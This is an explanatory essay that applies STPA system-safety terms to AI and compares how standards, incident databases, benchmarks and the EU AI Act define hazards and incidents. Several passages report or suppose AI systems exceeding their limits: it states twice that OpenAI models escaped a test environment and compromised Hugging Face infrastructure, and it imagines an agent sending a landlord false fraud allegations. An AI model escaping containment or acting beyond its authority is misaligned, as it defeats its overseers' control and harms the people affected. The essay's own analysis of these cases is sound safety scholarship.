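# Losses, hazards and safety constraints for AI systems, and whether AI failures differ from other software failures

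## What losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and safety constraints are

System safety is the branch of engineering that studies how systems of machines, software and people cause harm, and what conditions must hold to prevent it. It began in the 1950s, when American aerospace engineers needed a way to manage the complexity of military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its practitioners describe an accident in four layers. The first is the loss, which is the harm people care about, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a leaked file. The second is the hazard, the dangerous state the system was in before the loss. The third is the command or decision that put the system into that state or failed to keep it out, and the fourth is the reasons for that decision. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the loss is the death, the hazard is the car being too close to a person for its speed,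 and the bad decision is not braking. The reason may be that low sun shone into a camera, or that a manager cut the testing short.

Separating these layers helps in judging whether AI failures differ from other software failures, because the answer may well change from one layer to the next. A wrongly refused loan is the same loss whether a neural network, a spreadsheet or a clerk refused it, but the reasons for the refusal would be very different. Each layer therefore needs an exact definition before anyone can count or compare failures. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a free manual for working engineers, provides a strict set of definitions. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas are safety researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and their terms grew out of a disagreement with older safety engineering.

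### Accidents in which nothing broke

The older methods assume that no accident will happen if no component fails, which Leveson (2011) set out to refute in *Engineering a Safer World*. Fault tree analysis, for example, works back from an accident to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The engineer estimates how likely each failure is and adds a backup or a barrier where failure seems too likely. This suits valves and relays, which wear out at measurable rates, but it is much less useful for accidents in which every part meets its specification.

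Her standard case is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999. When the craft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement caused sensors in the footpads to send a brief false signal, as their designers knew it would. Programmers had written the onboard software to shut down the descent engines as soon as those sensors reported contact with the ground, so it shut them down about 40 metres up. The craft hit the surface at 50 miles per hour, according to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024). The legs, sensors and software had all met their requirements, but the software's requirements didn't mention the false signal. Leveson and Thomas suggest this may be because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

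Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026) analyzes a larger accident of the same type, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when the ethylbenzene inside it began to react with the catalyst. Everyone at the plant believed this reaction was impossible. Tests had once ruled it out, but the catalyst's composition had since changed, and no one had repeated the tests. As the pressure rose, an automatic device closed the line to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. The relief valves also worked but could not keep up, and the reactor burst.

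Such accidents need not be catastrophic. Leveson and Thomas also describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson concludes that safety and reliability are separate properties, and that a system can have either without the other. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe when a mechanism, person or rule within it keeps its behaviour within certain limits, and an accident means that nothing enforced those limits. This idea is the core of STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she proposed in 2004. STAMP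 still counts broken parts as one cause of accidents among several, though Leveson holds that software, strictly speaking, does not "fail".

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen, and engineers apply it through two methods. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, looks for accidents that have not happened yet, preferably while the design is still on paper. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, or CAST, explains one that has. A CAST analyst tries to find out why decisions that turned out to be unsafe looked reasonable to the people who made them; Leveson's account of Moerdijk draws on a CAST analysis. Both methods share one vocabulary, and STPA's four steps introduce it in order. (Well-controlled comparisons of STPA with its older rivals are still few.)

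### Losses, hazards and constraints

The first step of STPA is to define the purpose of the analysis. The analyst identifies the stakeholders and what each of them values, then turns each answer into a **loss**, which is an outcome the stakeholders find unacceptable. Losses usually include death, injury and property damage, but they can also include pollution, a failed mission, a damaged reputation or a leak of private data. Leveson reprints a list drawn up for a spacecraft bound for an icy moon, and one of its losses is that microbes from Earth are mistaken for native life on a later mission. That loss involves no injury or damage, only a false scientific belief that the stakeholders had decided was unacceptable. A definition this wide can cover an AI system that only produces a score or a paragraph of text. The one restriction is that a loss may not mention a component or a cause, so "loss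 of life through brake failure" should be written as "loss of life".

A **hazard** is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. This definition implies four tests, and much of the skill in the first step is in writing hazards that pass them.

A hazard is a state, not an event. Two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation are in a hazardous state. Their collision is an event, and by then the loss has happened. Leveson was less strict in 2011 and allowed analysts to write hazards as events if all of them took the same form, so a plant's hazard could be either the release of a chemical or its presence in the air. Still, defining hazards as states has a practical advantage, because a state lasts, which leaves time to notice it and act.

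A hazardous state must also lie inside the system boundary, which the analyst draws around whatever the designers can control. An aircraft flying too near a mountain is a hazard in this sense, but the mountain itself is not. The designers of a nuclear power station cannot choose the wind, or perhaps the distance to the nearest city, but they have some control over the release of radioactive material. Analysts keep losses and hazards separate mainly because a loss usually depends partly on things that no designer controls.

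Third, a hazard leads to a loss only under worst-case conditions. The release of a toxic cloud is a hazard even if the cloud drifts away over empty land and harms nobody. A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want. Flying is therefore not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight might crash, because aircraft are meant to fly.

The last test is that a hazard should not name a component or a component's fault. The handbook's example of a badly written hazard is "brake failure". For a road vehicle, a well-written version would be "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles". This wording covers the case where the brakes work but the software never applies them, whereas an analyst who starts from "brake failure" may never examine the software. A hazard should also not use the word "unsafe", because it is supposed to specify what unsafe means.

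This last test excludes any hazard that refers to a component, such as a neural network, so the claim that hazards are not specific to AI follows partly from the rules for writing them. It is still an open question whether AI systems get into states that no other kind of system does. The choice of definition also matters. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), a guide from the United Nations aviation agency, gives the STPA definition alongside the agency's own, which covers any condition or object that could contribute to an accident.

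The analyst derives a **safety constraint**, a condition the system must satisfy, from each hazard by inverting it. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". A second kind of constraint applies when prevention fails. For example, if two aircraft do come too close, the system must detect it and keep them from colliding. Neither kind prescribes a solution, because requiring a particular collision-avoidance device, for instance, would rule out better ideas. Constraints can also conflict. A train's doors must stay shut unless the train is stopped at a platform, but they must also open anywhere in an emergency, so the designers have to resolve the conflict.

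### Control structures and unsafe control actions

The second step is to draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what commands what. It is made up of loops in which a controller sends control actions down to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback to maintain a **process model**, its representation of the state of the process. This is a mental model in a human operator and may be just the values of a few variables in software. Engineers call the method for choosing commands from this model a control algorithm in a machine and decision-making in a person.

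Control loops can form a hierarchy. In aviation, air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew sets the automation, and the automation operates the brakes. Companies and regulators can appear at higher levels of the same diagram. An arrow shows only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that it also means obedience, since pilots sometimes disregard an instruction and are sometimes right to. The diagram alone can still expose a flaw, such as a controller that issues commands but gets no feedback on the state it needs to monitor.

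In the third step the analyst goes through the control actions one at a time and asks when each would be dangerous. An **unsafe control action** is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context, again assuming the worst of the environment. The context is essential, because engineers would never build in a command that was dangerous always. There are four kinds, which the handbook illustrates with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

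1. *Not provided.* The brake controller gives no Brake command as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing.
2. *Provided.* It gives the command during a normal take-off.
3. *Too early, too late or out of order.* It gives the command after landing, but too many seconds after the wheels touch down.
4. *Stopped too soon or applied too long.* It starts to brake on time and lets go before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

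The fourth kind applies only to actions that have a duration. If the designers had provided separate Start Braking and Stop Braking commands, letting go too soon would be a Stop Braking command given too early, which is the third kind. Leveson and Thomas call the list provably complete. Braking too weakly or on one side only, for example, belongs to the second kind, because the controller provides the action but in the wrong amount or direction.

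A full statement of an unsafe control action names the controller, the kind of unsafe action, the control action itself, the context and the hazard it leads to. The context has to describe the actual conditions. "The controller brakes during take-off" is therefore correct, while "The controller brakes because its data show a landing" is a mistake at this stage because it includes a cause.

### Loss scenarios and the chain between the terms

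The fourth step identifies causes, in the form of **loss scenarios**. A loss scenario explains either why a controller would issue an unsafe control action or why a good command would not be carried out. The handbook lists four kinds of cause for an unsafe control action. The controller may break down physically. Its algorithm may be wrong from the start or become wrong as circumstances change. Another controller may send it an unsafe instruction. Or its process model may not match reality, because feedback is false, late or missing, or because the controller misinterprets correct feedback.

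A controller can also misinterpret accurate sensor readings. When an aircraft's anti-skid system releases and grips the wheels in quick pulses, a wheel can stop turning for an instant. A brake controller that takes zero wheel speed to mean the aircraft has stopped will then stop braking while the aircraft is still moving. Other scenarios involve commands that are not carried out. For example, the brakes may grip, but the tyres slide over water on the runway. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common error in this step is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power", instead of describing a full scenario, which hides how factors combine.

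Each item in the analysis carries the label of the item above it. A scenario refers to an unsafe control action, which refers to one or more hazards. Each hazard refers to the losses it could cause, and each constraint refers to the hazard it guards against. An unsafe control action that refers to no hazard is a sign that the analyst has missed a hazard and should return to the first step. Thomas's account of the Mars lander crash illustrates the chain. The computer received a touchdown signal in mid-air (feedback), and its process model then showed the craft on the ground. The computer ordered the engines off while the craft was still in the air (the unsafe control action), and the lander crashed (the loss).

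### A delivery robot and a housing-benefit model

Two invented AI systems illustrate the terms. The first is a delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements and over crossings, with driving software that commands the brakes. The second is a model that a local authority uses to decide housing benefit, a payment that helps poor tenants with their rent. The model can order the payment system to suspend a household's benefit, and the suspension lasts until the model lifts it. Braking and suspending both have a duration, so all four kinds of unsafe control action apply to each. The system boundary encloses the robot in the first example and the authority's benefit operation, including its staff, in the second.

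| Item | Delivery robot | Housing-benefit model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | L-1: Death or injury of a person<br>L-2: Damage to property | L-1: A household loses its home<br>L-2: A household falls into debt |
| Hazards | H-1: Robot is too close to a person or object for its speed (L-1, L-2)<br>H-2: Robot is in a road lane while traffic has right of way (L-1, L-2) | H-1: An eligible household is without the benefit due to it (L-1, L-2)<br>H-2: A household is receiving more benefit than is due to it (L-2) |
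| Constraints from inverting the hazards | SC-1: Robot must keep the minimum distance for its speed from people and objects (H-1)<br>SC-2: Robot must be clear of road lanes whenever traffic has right of way (H-2) | SC-1: Every eligible household must have the benefit due to it (H-1)<br>SC-2: No household may receive more benefit than is due to it (H-2) |
| Constraint that limits harm | SC-3: If the robot is too close, it must detect this and limit the force of any contact (H-1) | SC-3: If an eligible household is without its benefit, the authority must detect the gap and make it good before rent arrears build up (H-1) |
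| Control action | Brake | Suspend payment |
| Unsafe: not provided | Software does not brake when a person is standing in the robot's path (H-1) | Model does not suspend payment when a household's entitlement has ended (H-2) |
| Unsafe: provided | Software brakes when the robot is halfway over a road and its path is clear (H-2) | Model suspends payment when a household is eligible (H-1) |
| Unsafe: too early, too late or out of order | Software brakes too late, when the gap to a person ahead is already shorter than the stopping distance (H-1) | Model suspends payment too early, in the weeks before a household's entitlement ends (H-1) |
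| Unsafe: stopped too soon or applied too long | Software releases the brakes too soon, while the robot is on a slope above a person (H-1) | Model keeps a suspension in force too long, after a household has become eligible again (H-1) |

The hazards in the right-hand column pass the same tests as those on the left. A household that doesn't receive its benefit may avoid a loss if it has savings or a patient landlord, but in the worst case it has neither, and the authority controls neither. An overpaid household may be fine until it has spent the money and the law requires the authority to reclaim it. "The model produces a false positive", which a data scientist would probably suggest as the hazard, describes a component's fault, as "brake failure" does. It doesn't cover an eligible household that goes without its benefit because a bank returned the payment, even though the model decided correctly.

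In both columns, avoiding one of the first two kinds of unsafe control action tends to make the other more likely. A robot that brakes at every shadow will eventually stand still in the road, and an authority that suspends payments at the first doubt protects its budget but withholds money from tenants who are entitled to it. As with the train doors, these are conflicts between constraints, and better engineering of the model alone will not remove them.

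If a clerk replaced the model, the losses, hazards and constraints would stay the same, word for word, and the unsafe control actions would need only a new subject. The scenarios that lead to those actions would change. A clerk suspends an eligible household's payment after reading the wrong line of a payslip. A conventional program does it because a programmer typed in last year's income limit. A model that learned from past cases might do it to a seasonal worker because one good month resembles the start of lasting income rises in those cases. All three produce the same entry in the table. The example suggests looking for differences between AI and other software in these causes, and in how often each unsafe control action occurs, before looking in the losses, hazards or constraints.

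### Physical and non-physical AI systems

The robot can hurt someone by touching them, but the benefit model can cause harm only through what other people and programs do with its output. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms that involve AI, records this difference with a field from a taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, using the definitions in the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. They answer "Yes" if the AI is "embedded in hardware that can interact with, affect, and change the physical objects" around it, with cars, robots and medical facilities as examples, and "No" if it cannot, which includes "systems that inform, detect, predict, or recommend". A **physical AI system** is one that gets a "Yes", and a **non-physical AI system** is one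 that acts only through information, such as a score, a text or a software command.

The field's title is a little misleading because it refers to whether the incident happened "in a domain with physical objects", while the definition beneath it is about the AI system. A hospital is full of physical objects, but a model that only recommends a drug dose there is coded "No", even if a nurse follows the advice and the patient dies. The category therefore doesn't show what kind of loss occurred. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* similarly note that incidents with physical objects are more likely to involve damage or injury, but that AI outside the physical domain can still lead to harm.

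The taxonomy has a separate field for whether an AI is embedded in a machine, and an embedded AI can be either physical or non-physical in the sense used here. A robot vacuum cleaner counts as embedded and is physical because it can move things. A camera that records only when its software detects a dog also counts as embedded, but it is non-physical because it changes nothing around it. A chatbot on a phone does not count as embedded, because the phone is only the user's means of reaching it.

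Leveson's group has applied STPA to systems that handle only information, where it is harder to keep to the tests for a hazard. A list of studies kept by MIT describes a 2023 analysis, written for the US Food and Drug Administration, of how American laboratories exchange diagnostic data. After interviewing fifty stakeholders, the researchers worked from two hazards: patients receiving less than acceptable care, and a loss of trust in laboratory data. The first is a state that a health system can be in and can control, but the second is a state of mind among doctors and patients, which looks more like a loss under the handbook's definitions.

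Some AI systems are hard to classify as physical or not. For example, a program in a data centre that opens a valve at a waterworks fifty miles away issues only a software command, but the valve moves. Whether the program is physical depends on whether the analyst counts the valve as part of the AI system, and CSET's wording leaves that unclear.

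## Other meanings of "hazard" in standards, incident reporting and AI benchmarks

Most documents about AI risk do not use "hazard" in the STPA sense of a dangerous system state. Depending on the document, the word can mean an object, an event or a category of text. The European Union's AI Act has its own reporting term, "serious incident". These differences can make figures from two sources hard to compare, because one scheme may count an event that another leaves out.

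### Four definitions

ISO/IEC Guide 51 is international guidance for people who write safety standards. Its 2014 edition defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Almost anything can be such a source, including a blade, a live wire or a bottle of bleach. A mountain is a hazard under Guide 51, though STPA excludes it because aircraft designers can't control it. The guide uses a separate term, "hazardous situation", for circumstances in which a hazard can reach people, property or the environment. This is closer to what Leveson and Thomas mean by a hazard.

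*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Near misses count as hazards. An AI incident is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event is therefore a hazard or an incident depending on whether it has led to harm yet. In STPA, by contrast, a hazard is a dangerous state that comes before the loss, so every accident includes one.

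The OECD uses "hazard" slightly inconsistently. Perset and Aranda add that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, which are sources of harm in the Guide 51 sense. They also put "hazard" at the bottom of one possible severity scale, which rises to "catastrophe", although their definition of a serious AI hazard covers events that could kill people. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats their definitions unchanged.

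*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses methods from systems safety to classify the causes of incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), but takes its definition of "hazard" from the OECD. In its framework, a hazard is therefore an event to be explained, like an incident, and not the dangerous state that precedes a loss.

In AI testing, a hazard can be a kind of text. AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts and uses a panel of language models to judge whether each reply breaks the rules for any of twelve "hazard categories". These fall into three groups:

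- *Physical:* violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of indiscriminate effect.
- *Non-physical:* non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and breaches of privacy or intellectual property.
- *Contextual:* sexual content and specialised advice on health, law, money or elections. These may be harmless in one product and unacceptable in another, so a tester can leave them out.

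In AILuminate, "physical" describes the harm that a text might encourage. A chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas therefore produces a physical hazard in AILuminate's sense, even though it is a non-physical system in CSET's. Ghosh and colleagues write that they follow the OECD's definitions, but they describe hazards as potential sources of harm, which is Guide 51's wording. They also state that they did not develop their categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

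The AI Act's "serious incident" is harm that has already happened. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, in Article 3(49), as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
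- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four would be losses in STPA. The OECD based its definition of "serious AI incident" on a draft of this text, but it includes violations of rights only if they are serious, a condition the Act does not set. On a literal reading of the Act, one unlawful decision about one person could be a serious incident. DLA Piper finds many of the Act's terms undefined or vague. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, mainly postponed deadlines and left the core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

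### A wrong drug dose that nobody takes

Suppose a woman with a headache asks a general-purpose chatbot how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day. The usual maximum is 4 grams, but the chatbot answers 8. She sees the lower figure on the packet and takes a normal dose.

| Scheme | What the event is | Whether it enters a count |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | An unsafe control action that leads to a hazard but no loss | No, because STPA is a method of analysis |
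| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Evidence of a hazard, since a chatbot that gives wrong doses is a potential source of harm | No, because the guide only supplies vocabulary |
| OECD | An AI hazard, as a near miss | Yes, if the press reports it |
| AI Incident Database | An incident, as a near harm | Yes, if someone reports it and an editor accepts it |
| AILuminate | A violation if the reply has no disclaimer, and otherwise an acceptable reply | Only if the question is one of the benchmark's own prompts |
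| EU AI Act | A malfunction, but not a serious incident | No |

Under AILuminate's guidelines, human annotators judge health advice by whether it carries a disclaimer and do not evaluate its accuracy. A reply that gives a dose of 8 grams therefore passes if it ends with "ask your pharmacist", while a reply that gives the correct dose of 4 grams fails if it has no such warning. This rule is easy to apply consistently to thousands of replies, but a good grade is no evidence that a chatbot gets doses right. AILuminate also classes this category as a contextual hazard rather than a physical one, although a wrong dose can kill.

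The chatbot's error meets only half of the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". The European Commission's draft guidance gives misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as examples of an "incident or malfunction", according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. But the error did not lead to serious harm, so the provider does not have to report it under the Act.

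Even if the woman had taken 8 grams and damaged her liver, the main reporting duty might not apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that this duty falls on providers of "high-risk" systems. A general-purpose chatbot is not necessarily one, but a separate duty could apply. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

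The OECD defines incidents and hazards clearly, but the distinction is less clear when applied to actual cases. Its public AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news stories into the two categories. In November 2026 the monitor listed a study in which chatbots had recommended fake or risky shopping sites in 4 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the chatbot. The monitor's summary mentions no shopper who lost money, but it labels the story an incident on the grounds that the answers had exposed users to fraud. By the same reasoning, a story about the paracetamol answer could be labelled an incident too.

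### Adding up incident figures

In mid-November 2026 the OECD's monitor showed a total of about 19,011 "incidents & hazards". The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1470 by the end of April, according to its *Incident report 2026 February March April* (2026). The sum of these two figures, more than 20,000, would count many events twice and include many in which nobody came to harm.

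Some of the OECD's hazards are not near misses. On one day in November, its monitor listed as hazards a German start-up's $30 million funding round for military drone software and a Federal Reserve governor's warning about jobs. Both fit the phrase "could plausibly lead to" because it is broad enough to cover almost any news about a powerful technology. Neither is a hazard in STPA, because neither describes the state of a particular system.

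The labels also depend on how journalists write. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a language model classifies each article about an event, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles focus on the danger and one on the damage, the event is labelled a hazard. The method changed in November 2024, and the OECD is still relabelling older entries, so the monitor's trend over time also needs careful interpretation.

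Counts from the AI Incident Database also depend partly on when and where its editors search. They added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, but some were older events they had missed, especially in the non-English press. The database's *Incident report 2026 May June July* (2026) warns against treating clusters in its records as measures of how often harm occurs. One batch contained many reports from Kosovo because an editor had searched the Kosovan press.

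Reports under the AI Act will have the opposite problem, because they will omit every near miss. If a government used them to measure how often chatbots give dangerous doses, it would learn only about the doses that seriously hurt someone. It might then conclude that European chatbots were safer than those in the OECD's data, when the two sources had counted different things. Some events that did cause damage may be missing too. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

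AILuminate's results should not be included in any such sum, because they give the share of bad replies to prompts that imitate malicious or vulnerable users, and nobody knows how often real users send such prompts. Figures from the two incident collections can be compared, but only after someone has rechecked every record in both to establish whether a loss occurred, what it was, and what state the system was in beforehand.

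### Losses that the car standards leave out

A narrow definition can also lead engineers to overlook harm they are supposed to prevent. Koopman and Widen (2024) make this objection to the standards for self-driving cars in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their first example is ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles. Its 2018 edition defines harm as physical injury or damage to people, and a hazard as a potential source of such harm that results from "malfunctioning behavior". These definitions imply that a car is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

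San Francisco's experience with driverless taxis contradicts this. A taxi that cannot handle a situation may stop in the road to avoid a crash. It is working as designed and has hit nobody, but it may be blocking a fire engine. The city's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department later counted 74. No case definitely led to an injury. On another occasion, a concert overloaded the mobile network and stranded a group of driverless taxis.

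Two related standards go some way towards meeting the objection. ISO 21448 adds accidents that result from incomplete requirements or from the limits of sensors, though it still concentrates on dangerous driving. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, widens "loss" to include damage to property and the environment and harm to animals. Koopman and Widen want to go further, and propose these definitions:

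- A *loss* is any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and "negative societal externalities", as well as harm to people, animals, property or the environment.
- *Risk* combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders.
- A *safety constraint* is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on any other aspect of the system.
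- *Safety engineering* is a methodical process of ensuring that the system meets all its safety constraints throughout its life, including after its release.
- A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that this engineering has succeeded.
- A system is *acceptable* if its safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints.

The word "pattern" covers cases in which the total harm falls but its distribution becomes worse. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Their broad idea of a constraint covers a car that rolls through stop signs. One manufacturer had to recall a system programmed to do this at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen argue that people would object to a machine that breaks traffic law by design, even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions.

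STPA already covers the blocked fire engine, mainly because an STPA hazard requires no malfunction. "Vehicle is in the path of an emergency vehicle" is a valid hazard, and stopping in the lane becomes an unsafe control action whenever a fire engine is coming. STPA also defines a loss at least as broadly as Koopman and Widen do, as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, but an ordinary list of losses that includes death and property damage would be enough for this case.

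The pattern of deaths is harder to fit into STPA. Stakeholders could list "pedestrians bear a growing share of road deaths" as a loss, but no single car can be in a state that leads to it, so the analyst would have to draw the system boundary around the whole fleet and the company that runs it. Koopman and Widen doubt that vehicle designers usually have the resources for analysis on that scale. They would rather impose rules directly, such as requiring a car to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates. STPA requires each constraint to trace back to a hazard and a loss, so a ban on rolling stops would need something like "the vehicle breaks traffic law" on the list of losses, which is possible but a little contrived.

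STPA also leaves the choice of losses to whoever does the analysis. A company that consults only its engineers and passengers may never list the fire department's concerns. Similarly, Koopman and Widen reject stretching the existing definitions because companies have an incentive to read a standard in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. STPA's definition addresses most of their objection in theory, but it does not require anyone to consider the losses they describe.

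Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the same types of mistake, so their examples do not show that self-driving cars cause new kinds of loss. A badly parked van can also block a fire engine. They say the difference is that the standards had relied on an attentive driver to notice the siren and move.

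## The theoretical case for and against a difference

Whether AI failures differ from other software failures is four questions, one for each layer of an accident. AI systems might cause different losses from other software, get into different hazards, or issue different unsafe control actions. Or only the loss scenarios might differ, so that AI systems issue the same unsafe commands as other software but for different reasons. People who disagree about whether AI failures are different are often talking about different layers.

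"Different" is also ambiguous. AI could fail in ways that no other software does, or it could fail in familiar ways more often. More frequent failures may only require more testing and backups, but existing methods of analysis could miss a new kind of failure altogether.

### Hazards that do not name the controller

The main argument for similarity, called the argument from implementation independence, starts from the STPA rule that losses and hazards may not name a component. In the *STPA Handbook*, a hazard is a condition that is unsafe "regardless of the cause". The losses and hazards therefore stay the same if an engineer replaces ordinary code with a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. They also stayed the same when a clerk took over from the housing-benefit model.

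An exercise at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives it some support. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) describe two teams that analysed a swarm of surveillance drones, which one person supervises with the help of an AI agent and a vision model. One team knew the design and the other knew only part of it. Both identified the same four losses: death or injury, damaged equipment, a failure to defend the base, and leaked information. They also agreed on most of the hazards, such as a drone flying too close to the ground. Walsh and colleagues say the results overlapped because hazards do not depend on how engineers implement a system.

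The team that had the design still missed a hazard that the other team found, a drone that nobody can control. Two competent teams can therefore list different hazards for the same technology, so a difference between the lists for an AI system and a conventional one may come from the analysts. Neither team repeated the analysis with conventional software in place of the AI, which would have been a more direct test.

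The argument would be empty if an analyst could make any hazard look neutral by rewording it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) provides a hard case. Its hazards for an AI coding agent include safeguards that do not match the capabilities or autonomy "of the deployed model". Taken literally, this breaks the rule against naming components. "Safeguards do not match what the system can do" would follow the rule, and would also describe a chemical plant whose relief valves are too small for its reactor. The rewording leaves out the fact that engineers can usually calculate the highest pressure a reactor will reach but cannot calculate what a new model will be capable of. But that is a reason why the safeguards might not match, so it belongs in the loss scenarios.

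### When nobody can list the functions in advance

Implementation independence holds only while the system's boundary and functions stay fixed. Suppose the housing authority replaces its benefit model with a general-purpose agent and tells it to clear a backlog of cases. The agent is a language model that can use email, a web browser and the authority's databases. The old model could only suspend and resume payments, but the agent can also write to a landlord to check a tenant's address and wrongly mention that the tenant is under investigation for fraud. If the landlord then refuses to renew the lease, the household loses its home. That loss was already on the old list, but the hazard, roughly "a landlord holds false information from the authority about a tenant", was not, because the old system could not write to landlords.

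A defender of the argument can reply that learning is irrelevant here. A clerk with an email account could write the same letter, so the authority should have compared the agent with a clerk, not with the old program. That is correct, and the new hazard can be described without mentioning AI, but it is difficult to find in advance. A conventional program can do only what its code provides for. Even a computer worm, which spreads to machines its author never listed, usually carries its commands with it. A general-purpose agent's actions depend on what a user asks for and which tools it can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, acting on computers that an analysis of their test environment would not normally have included.

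Traditional hazard analysis assumes that someone has settled these matters first. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) outlines an analysis that starts with the "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Engineers then divide this domain into scenarios and look for hazards in each. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) says that in machine learning the training or test data often define the domain only implicitly, and that the domain is especially hard to define for models such as GPT. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that the real system can behave in more ways than engineers assume possible. But it treats this as an old lesson from industrial disasters, and rejects the idea that AI is a wholly novel technology for which safety engineering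 must be reinvented.

STPA partly solves this problem because analysts can revise their list of hazards whenever they find an unsafe control action that fits none of them. They could also start with a catch-all hazard, such as "the system has changed something it has no authority over". This would cover both the letter and the break-in, but it gives little help in deciding which of an agent's countless possible actions to examine. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, in which analysts can probably state any hazard without mentioning AI but cannot expect to list every hazard before a general-purpose agent starts work.

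### Requirements for a model that nobody specified

Leveson gives a separate reason to expect AI and other software to fail in similar ways. Software doesn't wear out or stop at random as hardware does. In her account, it leads to a loss when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. She therefore attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements. The developers may have made wrong or incomplete assumptions about how the controlled system works or what the software should do, or left some state of the system or its environment unhandled. At Moerdijk, for instance, the developers deliberately included features in the control software that made the reaction harder for the operators to control.

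How this applies to a learned model is not obvious, because nobody writes down how the model should treat each case. Developers choose the training data and a measure of error, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model to reduce the error. The National Academies describe such models as "not specification driven" and find that established techniques for validating software are generally incompatible with them.

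One way to preserve Leveson's account is to treat the data and the measure of error as the requirement. This works well for a widely cited case that Kroll and colleagues describe. Developers built a model to identify patients who needed extra care, and used healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The model had learned what its developers specified, so the fault was in the requirement, and a hospital manager could have made the same mistake with a spreadsheet formula.

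The approach works less well when a vision model trained to detect pedestrians misses one. The requirements were correct and the hardware is sound. In ordinary software this would be a coding error, and a programmer could find and correct the faulty line, but here there isn't one. If the pedestrian looked like nothing in the training data, the case fits Leveson's category of unhandled conditions. But models also make mistakes on familiar kinds of image. Training rarely eliminates error, and the National Academies point out that even a perfect score on the training data would not guarantee one on new images.

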